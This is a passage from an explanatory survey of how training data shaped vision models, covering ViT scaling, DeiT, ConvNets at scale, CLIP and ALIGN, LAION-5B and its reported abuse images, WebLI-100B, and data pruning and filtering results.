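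The largest network in "Scaling Vision Transformers" reached 90.45% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, almost 2 points above the best earlier transformer. On a version of the test with corrected labels, the new network scored 90.8% and the earlier one 90.7%, so ImageNet had become a poor test of what further data could add.

The gains were larger when labelled examples were scarce. A linear classifier on the largest network's features reached 69.5% on ImageNet with one labelled picture per category, 1,000 in all. With ten per category it reached 84.9%, compared with 76.8% for the ResNet from *Big Transfer (BiT)*. The 84.9% is also higher than the 81.3% the same ResNet reached when it trained on the entire contest set alone.

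Pretraining on JFT had probably included many examples of most of the objects in the test, since Sun and colleagues had matched 941 of JFT-300M's labels to ImageNet categories. The network mainly needed the few labelled pictures to connect features it had already learned to ImageNet's names, so these results don't mean that it learned a new kind of object from one picture. Part of the improvement also came from the way Zhai and colleagues trained the network, with weight decay 100 times stronger on the last layer than on the rest. This made the features better for learning from few examples but lowered accuracy on JFT itself. On a set of 19 varied tasks with 1,000 examples each, the largest network scored 78.3%, only slightly more than the 77.6% of the best earlier transformer.

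### Better before the first pass was over

Zhai and colleagues also trained the same transformers on JFT-300M and on JFT-3B with everything else unchanged. Training on JFT-3B improved ImageNet accuracy by about 1 point for both a small network and a large one. The networks trained on JFT-3B were already ahead before the others had completed one pass over JFT-300M, which takes about 73,000 steps of 4,096 images, so overfitting to repeated images cannot explain this early lead.

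Until that point, no network had been trained on any image twice, so repetition can't explain the early lead. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reduced overfitting was not the only cause of the improvement.

The early lead must also have come from the contents of JFT-3B and not from its size. Both networks had received the same number of different pictures by then, and pictures that a network hasn't yet received can't affect its weights, so a random tenth of JFT-3B should have worked just as well up to that point. In the table above, 300 million and 3 billion images gave the same score after 82 million presentations, as they should if the smaller set was a random sample of the larger. JFT-3B has about 30,000 labels instead of 18,291, and its makers may have selected or labelled the pictures better. The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

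### Transformers trained on ImageNet alone

Two months after the vision transformer appeared, Touvron, Cord and colleagues at Facebook (2020) showed in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* that the Base version could do well without JFT-300M. They trained the same design on the contest set alone and reached 83.1% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for the original. Training took about three days on one machine.

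Most of the improvement came from altering the training pictures much more heavily than before. One method, Mixup, blends two pictures and their labels, so the correct label might be 70% cat and 30% dog. Another, CutMix, pastes a piece of one picture onto another. Removing both lowered accuracy before the final fine-tuning from 81.8% to 75.8%. A third method puts several altered copies of the same picture into each batch, and leaving it out lowered accuracy to 76.5%.

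The group raised accuracy further with distillation, training one network (the student) to reproduce the predictions of another (the teacher). Training gave equal weight to the true label and the teacher's top prediction. With a convolutional network as the teacher and more than three times as much training, the student reached 85.2% accuracy, a point above the original Base transformer pretrained on JFT-300M.

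The student's accuracy depended on the choice of teacher. A transformer teacher with 81.8% accuracy produced a student with 81.9%, while a convolutional teacher with 81.7% produced one with 82.7%. Touvron and colleagues think the student probably learned some of the convolutional network's assumptions from that network's answers. If so, the distilled transformer still relied on those assumptions, but got them from a teacher rather than from more photographs. However, the transformer that scored 83.1% had no teacher, so the original transformer's weakness on ImageNet came largely from how its designers had trained it.

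The Facebook group tested nothing larger than the Base network, which had gained little from JFT-300M. Their result therefore doesn't show that the Large and Huge transformers could perform as well without that data set.

In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) measured more systematically how far training techniques could make up for having less data. They found that well-chosen alterations to the pictures, together with methods such as dropout, helped about as much as using ten times more images. Transformers trained this way on the full ImageNet matched or beat the original ones trained on JFT-300M. Reaching a given accuracy took roughly the same amount of computation whether the networks used these methods or more images. When training on the full ImageNet was short, however, the same methods made all but the largest networks worse.

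Accuracy on ImageNet also understated the benefit of more data. Steiner and colleagues compared training for 300 passes over the contest set with training for 30 passes over the full ImageNet, which takes about the same computation. The difference was unclear on ImageNet's validation pictures, but the network trained on more images was significantly better on the set of 19 varied tasks, which includes satellite and medical pictures. The contest set is apparently enough for a network to learn ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but features for other tasks benefit from a wider range of pictures.

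### Convolutional networks with the same computing power

Other researchers questioned whether transformers had overtaken convolutional networks in general or only older designs. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined design changes that others had tried separately and produced a purely convolutional network that could compete with the best transformers of the time.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) made the comparison in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* using Google's largest collection, JFT-4B, which has about 4 billion images in 30,000 classes. They used NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2021, without changing the design. The table compares their best network with three transformers trained on JFT-3B. Computation is in thousands of core hours on Google's TPU-v4 processors, and the figures for the transformers are estimates.

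| Network | Computation for pretraining | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | 280 | 90.45% |

A change to the fine-tuning raised the NFNet's score to 90.4%. The best NFNet trained without extra data had reached 86.8%, so convolutional networks also benefited greatly from billions of images. The comparison is slightly uneven because the collections differed a little and the NFNets were designed to run fast on these processors. All four scores are also close to the level at which errors in ImageNet's labels obscure real differences. Still, Smith and colleagues have good grounds for saying that no strong evidence favours pretrained transformers over pretrained convolutional networks. Earlier studies had mostly compared transformers with the original ResNet design.

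Even with 4 billion images, the best use of computation beyond about 5,000 core hours was to enlarge the network and make more than one pass over the collection. The best network was trained for eight passes.

Brain recordings provide a separate test of whether large data sets make designs more alike. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared more than 600 trained networks with eight collections of recordings from humans and macaques. They measured how well a linear function of each network's features predicted the brain's responses to the same pictures.

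With few training images, network designs differed widely in how well they predicted brain responses. CORnet-S, a convolutional network modelled on the visual system, did well after very little training, while vision transformers did poorly. The gaps shrank as data and computation grew, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. Adding images improved predictions more than adding parameters.

This is the same pattern as in image classification, on a measure unrelated to ImageNet's labels. But all the designs' scores levelled off, and networks that approach the same ceiling will have similar scores even if they work differently. When Gokce and colleagues trained some of the networks further on brain recordings, the transformers usually improved more than the convolutional networks, so the designs had not become interchangeable.

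## From tags to captions, 2021 to 2024

The networks that learned from ImageNet, JFT or hashtags could output only labels from a fixed list. The last layer of such a network has a separate set of weights for each label, so adding "wormsnake" to the list means adding weights and training them on labelled pictures of wormsnakes. Training on a fixed list also discards most of what people write about their pictures. If the caption is "our dog asleep on a red sofa", a network with labels only for dogs and sofas gets no information about sleeping or the colour red.

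In 2021 two groups trained networks on whole captions instead of tags. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with web text. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) described Google's ALIGN, which used 1.8 billion pairs. Both systems can sort pictures into categories a user names in words, including ones nobody had in mind during training.

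### Matching pictures with captions

Radford and colleagues first trained a network to write each picture's caption. It learned to recognise ImageNet's categories a third as fast as a simpler network that predicted which words the caption contained, in any order. Predicting the exact words is hard because people can describe the same picture in many ways. The group then switched to contrastive training, in which the network only has to match each picture in a batch to its caption. Contrastive training was four times as efficient as predicting unordered words.

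One step of contrastive training works like this:

1. The program draws a batch of N pictures with their captions. CLIP used 32,768 pairs at a time and ALIGN 16,384.
2. An image encoder, which is a ResNet or a vision transformer in CLIP, turns each picture into a vector (a list of numbers). A text encoder turns each caption into a vector of the same size. The program scales all the vectors to length 1.
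3. The program compares every picture with every caption by taking the dot product of their vectors. The result, their similarity, lies between −1 and 1.
4. For each picture, the program turns its similarities to all N captions into probabilities. The loss is the cross-entropy, with the picture's own caption as the right answer. The program then does the same for each caption, with the pictures as the possible answers.
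5. The update changes both encoders so that matching vectors become more similar and the others less similar.

For the pictures, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ_i log [exp(x_i·y_i/σ) / Σ_j exp(x_i·y_j/σ)]

where x_i is the vector of picture i, y_j is the vector of caption j, and σ, the temperature, controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. Suppose a batch has three pairs, and a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption, 0.20 to a caption about a bus and 0.10 to one about apples. With σ = 0.07, CLIP's starting value, the probabilities are 77.1%, 18.5% and 4.4%, and the loss for this picture is 0.26. With σ = 0.01, the lowest value CLIP allowed, the right caption would get more than 99.99%. Both systems learn σ along with the weights.

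A full CLIP batch contains about 1.07 billion wrong pairings. A model learns more when it has many wrong captions to rule out. When Jia and colleagues used only a quarter of the wrong captions, accuracy on an ImageNet test fell from 64.6% to 63.3%. But some captions counted as wrong also describe the image correctly. If two pictures in a batch show similar dogs, training treats each one's caption as a mistake for the other.

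### Classifying pictures by name

To use CLIP for zero-shot classification, the user writes a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a fox". The text encoder turns the phrases into vectors, which replace the weights in a classifier's last layer. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.26 to the phrase for "fox", 0.23 to the one for "dog" and 0.21 to the one for "cat". With σ = 0.01, the probabilities are 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%, so CLIP picks "fox". To add a category for wolves, the user only has to write another phrase.

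The wording of each category's text affects accuracy. "Boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete, and "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet" makes clear that the dog is meant. Web captions are also rarely a single word, so a bare category name is an unusual input for the text encoder. On ImageNet, putting each name into the phrase "a photo of a ..." raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Averaging the vectors of 80 different phrases added another 3.5 points.

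CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet in this way, the same as the original 50-layer ResNet, which had trained on all 1.28 million of the contest's labelled images. An earlier system that learned from Flickr captions had reached 11.5% in 2017. More data was only one reason for the improvement. CLIP trained on about ten times as many images, but it also used nearly 100 times as much computation per prediction and probably more than 1,000 times as much in training. When Radford and colleagues trained a 50-layer version of CLIP on the older system's Flickr photographs, it matched the 11.5% within a day on one graphics processor.

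ALIGN used four and a half times as many pairs as CLIP but scored only slightly higher, at 76.4%. With linear probes the two were again almost equal, at 85.5% and 85.4%. OpenAI had chosen CLIP's pairs more carefully, searching for text that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases and keeping at most 20,000 pairs for each, which prevented common subjects from dominating the data. Google applied only simple filters to ALIGN's pairs, such as discarding text that accompanied more than ten images. The networks also differed, so we can't tell from these results how much the selection helped.

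Jia and colleagues measured how much noisy captions hurt performance when the model design stayed the same. They compared random samples of ALIGN's data with Conceptual Captions, about 3 million image-caption pairs that other Google researchers had cleaned heavily. They scored each network by the share of ImageNet test pictures whose nearest neighbour in the training set, according to the network's features, had the right label.

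| Training data | ImageNet score |
|---|---|
| 3 million cleaned pairs | 48.7% |
| 3 million ALIGN pairs | 41.3% |
| 6 million ALIGN pairs | 47.9% |
| 12 million ALIGN pairs | 51.4% |

So four times as many noisy pairs more than made up for the noise. When the dataset was already much larger, adding pairs did little for this score. Using all of ALIGN's data instead of a random tenth raised it from 68.8% to 69.3%. The same change helped more with finding the right caption for a picture, raising that score from 52.0% to 55.4%.

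### Where CLIP did badly

Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a linear classifier trained on labelled examples for each task, using features from an ImageNet-trained ResNet. CLIP did better on 16 of 27 data sets. It was weak at recognising satellite images, tumours and German traffic signs, at counting objects, and at estimating the distance to the nearest car. It also read only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99% for LeNet-5 in 1998. The researchers found almost no pictures resembling MNIST digits in CLIP's training set. They concluded that CLIP does little to make networks better at handling unfamiliar pictures, and instead relies on a training set so varied that few pictures are unfamiliar.

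A few labelled examples could even make CLIP less accurate. A linear probe on its features needed about four labelled pictures per category to match the zero-shot result, so a user with only one or two got better results without them. By contrast, five volunteers asked to name breeds of cats and dogs improved from 54% correct without examples to 76% after seeing one picture of each breed. CLIP scored 93.5% without examples, although its training set had probably included many captioned pictures of these breeds.

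The zero-shot scores also somewhat overstate how well CLIP would do on a task with no labelled data, because the researchers repeatedly checked it against thousands of labelled validation images while developing it. Copies of test images in the training set mattered much less, rarely changing accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

### LAION-5B and a controlled comparison

OpenAI and Google kept their collections private. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a public alternative with 5.85 billion image-text pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. LAION, a non-profit, took image links and alt text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept the pairs in which an OpenAI CLIP network gave the image and text similar vectors.

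With the public data, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) could vary the number of pairs and the length of training separately in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*. The table gives the zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, of a transformer with the same design as the best version of CLIP.

| Image presentations | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2.3 billion pairs |
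|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 61.1 | 69.3 | 68.9 |
| 13 billion | 64.0 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| 34 billion | 64.8 | 73.9 | 75.2 |

After seeing 13 billion examples, counting repeats, the network did equally well whether it had trained on 400 million pairs about 32 times each or 2.3 billion pairs fewer than six times each. The larger set helped only in the longest runs, by 1.3 points for this network and 2.4 for a smaller one, so stopping at 13 billion would have hidden this benefit.

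The results for 80 million pairs are harder to explain. After 3 billion presentations, the network had made about 38 passes through them and was already 8 points behind, though training had repeated the 400 million pairs almost as often with little harm. Either repetition does harm sooner with a small set, or these 80 million pairs were unusual in some way. Cherti and colleagues compared their set of 400 million with a random sample of the larger collection and found no real difference, but they report no such check for the 80 million.

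They also fitted power laws relating the error to the total computation used for training, instead of the number of images. On ImageNet, the exponent was 0.11 for networks trained on LAION's data and 0.16 for OpenAI's networks. If there is no error floor, halving the error takes about 550 times the computation for the LAION networks and 76 times for OpenAI's. For finding the COCO photograph that matches a caption, the exponent was higher for the LAION networks, at 0.08, than for OpenAI's, at 0.05. The exponents for OpenAI rest on very few networks, all trained on the same 400 million pairs, so they reflect the effect of network size but not of adding data.

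A more convincing comparison uses two networks of the same design, each trained on about 400 million image-caption pairs and shown about 13 billion examples, counting repeats. The network trained on OpenAI's data did better on ImageNet, scoring 75.5% against 73.1% for the one trained on LAION's. The LAION network did better on COCO, where it placed the right photograph among the first five results for 68.4% of captions, against 61.1% for the OpenAI network. The choice of pairs can matter more than having several times as many, and no single test can show which collection is better.

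Cherti and colleagues suspect that the two selection methods caused the difference, though they didn't test this. OpenAI's search terms included every noun entry in WordNet, the source of ImageNet's categories, so OpenAI's collection may suit ImageNet unusually well. LAION chose pairs by how well picture and text matched, which is close to what the COCO test measures.

CLIP's weaknesses persisted after training on 2.3 billion pairs. A transformer with 632 million parameters reached 78.0% accuracy on ImageNet but correctly classified only 73% of MNIST's digits. It identified the camera height in NORB's photographs of toys 11% of the time, the same rate as random guessing among nine heights.

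### New photographs for an old test

Accuracy on ImageNet had by then become an unreliable guide to accuracy on other photographs, even very similar ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure. They took Flickr photographs from about the same period and gave workers on Mechanical Turk the original instructions. Every network they tried scored about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%.

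Researchers had been tuning their networks on the same 50,000 validation images for years, so the old scores might simply have been inflated. In that case the newest networks, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less. Accuracy on the new images followed

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

in percentage points, so each point gained on the old test brought a little more than a point on the new one. Chance could account for only about 1 point of the drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that their photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, accuracy returned almost exactly to the old level. A small change in how people chose the pictures had cost as much accuracy as the field had gained in about five years.

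CLIP's accuracy fell only 6 points on the new photographs, from 76.2% to 70.1%. The formula predicts 64.4% for an ImageNet-trained network with the same original score. The difference of nearly 6 points is CLIP's effective robustness, which excludes any gain that comes from being more accurate in general. CLIP also did well on sketches, artworks and household objects at odd angles. Across seven such tests, it reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the other pictures by up to 75%.

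Most of this advantage disappeared when Radford and colleagues trained a linear classifier for CLIP on ImageNet's own images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points, but average accuracy on the seven other tests fell slightly. The classifier had apparently learned patterns in ImageNet's photographs that didn't hold elsewhere.

### Captions or photographs

CLIP differed from ordinary ImageNet networks in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of images, the kind of images, the captions, the phrases used for zero-shot classification, and the contrastive loss.

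Earlier work had largely ruled out the number of training images as the reason some networks lose less accuracy than others on new photographs. Networks trained on a random subset of a data set are less accurate, but on new photographs they lose as much accuracy as other networks that started with the same accuracy.

To test whether captions made networks more robust, Fang and colleagues needed photographs with both captions and checked labels. Many of ImageNet's pictures came from Flickr, so the researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. For 94% of these pictures, the text included the name of the ImageNet category. The team then trained one 50-layer ResNet on the images and captions, using CLIP's method, and another on the same images and their labels. The network trained on captions was no more robust than the one trained on labels.

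They also did the reverse with 15 million Flickr photographs. They trained a network on the images alone, then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories, used the matches as ordinary labels and discarded the rest of the text. This classifier was about as accurate as one trained with CLIP's method on the same photographs. In all the experiments, large gains in robustness came only from changing which photographs the networks trained on. Captions helped indirectly, by allowing networks to train on a wide variety of pictures without anyone being paid to label them.

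The evidence on captions comes from networks far weaker than CLIP. The best one trained on ImageNet's recovered captions reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so language might still contribute to robustness in larger and more accurate networks. Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to the diversity of the web photographs, but comparing whole collections can't identify which kind of diversity matters.

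### How often a concept appears

Zero-shot classification, like robustness, may depend on which photographs a network has trained on. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training collections, each with between 3 million and 400 million image-caption pairs. The concepts came from 27 standard tests and included objects, scenes and actions. They counted a pair only if its caption contained the concept's name and an image-tagging network found the concept in the picture. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP networks and 24 image generators.

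Performance on a concept rose by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in the number of pairs containing it. Models therefore did worse on rare concepts, and more than two thirds of concepts hardly appeared at all relative to the size of the collections. Collecting from another part of the web wouldn't help much, because the same concepts tended to be rare in every collection.

Two further experiments tested other explanations. Networks might do well on common concepts only because the training set holds near-copies of the test pictures, so the researchers examined a network trained on a set of 200 million images after the 50 million most similar to the test pictures had been removed. Its accuracy was much lower, but the trend remained. The same trend appeared in networks trained on 30 million artificial images with artificial captions.

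The study compares different concepts without changing how often any one of them appears, so rare concepts may be harder for other reasons. A wormsnake looks much like other small brown snakes, and a photographer who can't name it won't write a useful caption. The artificial images partly address this objection, because a concept that is rare on the web need not be rare among them. Averaging over concepts with similar frequencies also hides how much individual concepts differ. The counts depend on a tagging network that may miss rare things. In some plots, performance dipped slightly for the most common concepts.

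Meta's later experiment with Xray-Visual comes closer to a direct test, because it changed how often common and rare words appeared in training. The large gain in ImageNet accuracy supports the idea that frequency affects what a network learns, but it doesn't confirm the log-linear relationship for individual concepts.

Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the ocarina and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP networks they tried scored lower on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. But among the larger networks, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 more points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose.

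In their title they object to the term "zero-shot", because the networks had usually trained on pictures of the things in the test. Radford and colleagues had used the term to mean that the data set was new to the network, not that the objects were. The objection still matters to anyone who takes a high zero-shot score as a sign that a network can recognise something it has never been trained on.

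### What unreviewed collections contained

Nobody can look through billions of images, so web collections include whatever their filters miss. OpenAI did not filter CLIP's training pairs for offensive content. When Radford and colleagues gave CLIP a choice of labels for photographs of faces, it assigned non-human labels to 14.4% of the photographs of Black people, compared with 0% to 7.6% for the other groups. Google used LAION data for its image generator, Imagen, but decided in 2022 not to release the generator. According to Fortune (2023), an audit of the data had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

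In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included images of child sexual abuse. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) puts the number at more than 1,000, based on a check of only part of the collection. The researchers computed a short code, called a hash, from each image they checked and compared it with the hashes of abuse images that investigators had already identified. This method can't find abuse images that are new to investigators, so the true number was probably higher.

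LAION replied that its data sets contain only links, and that it had filtered them for illegal content before release. But anyone who trains a network on them has to download the images behind the links. David Thiel, the study's lead author, told 404 Media that people who had downloaded the full set had illegal images unless they "took some extraordinary measures to stop it".

LAION withdrew the collection and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had used lists from child-protection organisations to find and remove 2,236 links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. The new version does not change copies that people had already downloaded or networks they had already trained.

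## What one hundred billion images add to ten billion, and what filtering removes

The largest image-text collections described before 2025 held about 10 billion pairs. Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind built WebLI-100B, ten times larger, to measure what the extra pairs would add. They removed harmful images, personal information and copies of images used in more than 90 tests, but did not filter for quality or language. They took random samples of 1% and 10% to get sets of 1 and 10 billion pairs with the same mix of contents.

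Wang's group used a form of contrastive training on transformers of three sizes (Base, Large and Huge), the largest with about 600 million parameters. Every network received 100 billion image presentations, whichever dataset it trained on. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of data better than the learning curves of 2017 and 2018, in which networks with more images also trained for longer. The group also lowered the learning rate in the same way before every evaluation so that, unlike in 2017, no score comes from an unfinished run.

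### Where the extra pairs helped

The table gives the Huge network's error in per cent. Dollar Street contains photographs of household items from homes around the world, and GeoDE contains photographs of everyday objects from six regions. For the two tests of place, the researchers trained a classifier on ten labelled photographs per place and measured how often it misidentified where a new photograph was taken.

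| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| COCO, finding a photograph's caption | 48.6 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| Naming landmarks | 48.1 | 40.1 | 38.8 |
| Dollar Street, naming the item | 50.0 | 48.6 | 47.4 |
| Dollar Street, placing the photograph | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| GeoDE, placing the photograph by country | 56.9 | 50.2 | 47.6 |

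Increasing the data from 1 to 10 billion pairs cut ImageNet error by 4.0 percentage points, but increasing it from 10 to 100 billion cut it by only 0.7. For identifying where Dollar Street photographs were taken, the same two increases cut error by 5.5 and 5.4 points. The second increase removed about 3% of the remaining errors on ImageNet and 9% on Dollar Street.

Part of the first gain on ImageNet arose because repeating the smaller dataset too many times reduced accuracy. With 1 billion pairs, the Huge network's accuracy fell from 71.0% after 33 passes to 70.4% after 100. With 10 billion pairs, it rose from 73.0% to 74.4% over the same period.

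Wang and colleagues divide their tests into Western-centred ones, such as ImageNet and COCO, and tests of cultural variety. If the extra 90 billion pairs had made no difference, changes at least as large as those on the Western tests would arise by chance about 90% of the time (p = 0.9), and changes at least as large as those on the cultural tests about 0.2% of the time (p = 0.002). The larger set gave better results in 16 of the 18 cultural comparisons (six tests at three network sizes). However, the six tests draw on only three collections of photographs, so they are less independent than the calculation assumes.

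The researchers attribute the gains partly to rare concepts. A random tenth of a collection holds about a tenth of the pictures of each thing. If 100 billion pairs include a million pictures of teapots, 10 billion still include about 100,000, which is plenty. A type of clay stove that appears in 200 pictures would appear in about 20 at 10 billion pairs and 2 at 1 billion, the smallest set. ImageNet consists mostly of common things like teapots, so it is a poor test of the benefit of a very large collection.

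### When the gains appeared

The scores from earlier in training support this explanation for languages but cast doubt on it for Dollar Street. The table shows the Huge network's accuracy, in per cent, at placing Dollar Street photographs and at finding the right Telugu caption for a picture. Telugu, a language of southern India, accounts for 0.036% of the web pages in the collection.

| Image presentations | Dollar Street, 10 billion pairs | Dollar Street, 100 billion | Telugu, 10 billion pairs | Telugu, 100 billion |
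|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 29.4 | 35.2 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 10 billion | 37.2 | 42.2 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| 33 billion | 40.9 | 44.6 | 23.0 | 27.4 |
| 100 billion | 40.9 | 46.3 | 26.9 | 34.7 |

After 3 billion presentations, each network had trained on 3 billion pairs, without repeats, drawn at random from the same source, so the size of the whole collection could not yet have mattered. Yet the network with the larger set was already 5.8 points ahead on Dollar Street, slightly more than its final lead of 5.4. For the Base networks, the lead also appeared at the start and barely grew. It widened much only for the Large networks, from 2.4 to 5.8 points. Chance differences between training runs might explain the early gaps, or the samples might not have been as alike as intended. Either way, the experiment's best-known result is weaker evidence for the value of new images than it appears from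 the final scores.

As expected, the two networks had similar accuracy on Telugu until the smaller set began to repeat, and then their accuracy diverged. If Telugu's share of the pairs matched its share of web pages, 10 billion pairs would include about 3.6 million in Telugu, and 100 billion would include about 36 million. With 1 billion pairs, or about 360,000 in Telugu by the same estimate, accuracy never got far above 4%.

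### Other languages, and bias

Telugu is one of seven languages that Wang and colleagues class as low-resource. Together, the seven account for 0.8% of the pages. On a test with captions in 36 languages, training on 100 billion pairs instead of 10 billion cut the Huge network's average error from 73.7% to 70.9% for these seven and from 43.1% to 41.8% for the more common languages. The difference was smaller in smaller networks. For Maori, which accounts for 0.001% of the pages, the error stayed at about 99%.

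Changing the mix helped these languages more than adding pairs did. The group repeated examples in the seven languages until each made up 1% of the training material, much as Facebook's researchers had repeated photographs with rare hashtags. With 10 billion pairs, this lowered the Large network's average error on those languages from 77.1% to 72.0%. Training on 100 billion pairs in their original proportions lowered it only to 75.0%. The repetition raised ImageNet error slightly, from 29.7% to 30.5%.

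More data had little effect on social bias. When the researchers made the Huge network choose between "male" and "female" for random ImageNet pictures, it chose "male" 85.0% of the time after training on 10 billion pairs and 86.6% after 100 billion. Its associations between gender and occupation did not weaken either.

Training on 100 billion pairs instead of 10 billion had mixed effects on the gaps in accuracy between groups. On GeoDE, the gap between the best and worst regions narrowed at all three network sizes, from 4.0 to 2.8 points for the Large network. But the Base network's accuracy fell in five of the six regions, so its narrower gap is hardly an improvement in fairness. On Dollar Street, the Huge network trained on 100 billion pairs recognised 66% of items from the richest homes and 34% from the poorest, a gap of 32 points, compared with 33 points when trained on 10 billion.

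The group also joined the Large network to a language model and fine-tuned the combined model to answer questions about pictures, read text in them and write captions. In one of the two set-ups, the average score was 75.1 when the image network was trained on 1 billion pairs, 73.7 with 10 billion and 75.3 with 100 billion, so a hundredfold increase in images made no clear difference.

### Discarding the redundant images

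The success with rare languages suggests that the choice of training images can matter more than their number. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) made the theoretical case for this, arguing that error falls slowly, as a power of the number of examples, because most new examples repeat information from earlier ones.

They analysed a perceptron, a single-layer classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. The procedure has four steps:

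1. Train a first classifier briefly on all the examples.
2. Measure each example's margin, which is how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary. A large margin marks an easy example and a small one a hard example.
3. Keep only the hardest fraction f.
4. Train a new classifier from the start on those.

When examples are chosen at random, the perceptron's error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so halving the error takes twice as many examples. Keeping only the hardest examples, as a fixed fraction of the original collection, lowers the error, but it eventually falls in proportion to 1/n again. If the fraction kept shrinks as the collection grows, the error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. Each additional batch of a given size then cuts the error by at least the same factor, because examples close to the boundary between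 classes keep adding information about where it lies.

This works only if the first classifier ranks the examples well. If its boundary is 10 degrees away from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a large collection brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. The theory also predicts that when examples are scarce, keeping the easy ones works better, because a classifier has to learn the general pattern before the exceptions. Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal in an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

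The practical gains on ImageNet were much smaller than the theory allows. The best methods could discard 20% of the contest set with almost no loss of accuracy. One of them used Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores, which take a great deal of computation. Another method took less computation and needed no labels. It grouped the pictures by their features and discarded those closest to the centre of a group, which tended to be near-repeats of one another. It matched the memorisation scores until only 70% to 80% of the pictures were left. Most of the other methods, which were developed on small data sets, did poorly. ImageNet may be unusually hard to prune because people had already removed many useless pictures from it.

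Every pruning method also made the class sizes more uneven, and the researchers had to partly rebalance the classes to maintain accuracy. An average score can hide this kind of loss if the test has few examples of what the pruning removed.

*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) disputes the larger claim. It argues that methods which score examples one by one generally fail when they keep 30% or less of the data, the range where error would have to fall faster than a power law for the claim to hold. Even if the claim is right, the favourable curve counts only the images kept. Pruning saves training time, but somebody still has to collect the larger set first.

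### Filtering a fixed pool

Raw web data leave far more room for improvement than ImageNet. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) ran a contest in choosing training data, described in *DataComp*. They supplied 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl and fixed the network, the training program and the number of image presentations, also 12.8 billion. Competitors could change only which pairs the network trained on. The table gives the percentage scores for several of the organisers' own filters.

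| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet, zero-shot | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 62.1 |
| LAION's rules | 1.3 billion | 75.5 | 63.6 |
| The 30% with the best match between picture and text | 3.8 billion | 76.4 | 65.0 |
| The same 30%, if also similar to ImageNet pictures | 1.4 billion | 79.2 | 66.3 |

The last filter discarded almost nine tenths of the pool and raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 points. The resulting network also beat OpenAI's CLIP network of the same design by 3.7 points with the same amount of computation. Training on random subsets of the pool always gave worse results than training on the whole, so the benefit came from which pairs the filter kept.

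The ImageNet score overstates how much this filter helps, though, because the filter makes the training set more like the test. Gadre and colleagues sorted the pictures into 100,000 groups by their features and kept only the groups closest to ImageNet's own training images. The average over all 38 tests rose less, by 4.2 points, and LAION's rules gave better results for matching pictures with captions.

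### Why the best filter depends on the length of training

DataComp fixed the amount of training at each of its four scales. Sachin Goyal, Pratyush Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, varied it and found that a filter that helps in short training can hurt in longer training. They used DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs and a filter like LAION's, which kept about 10% of them. After training on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, a network given the filtered set scored 7.5 points higher on average over 18 tests than one given the whole pool. Beyond about 450 million, the network given the whole pool scored higher. By then, one network had gone through the filtered set about 35 times, while the other had gone through the whole pool fewer than four times.

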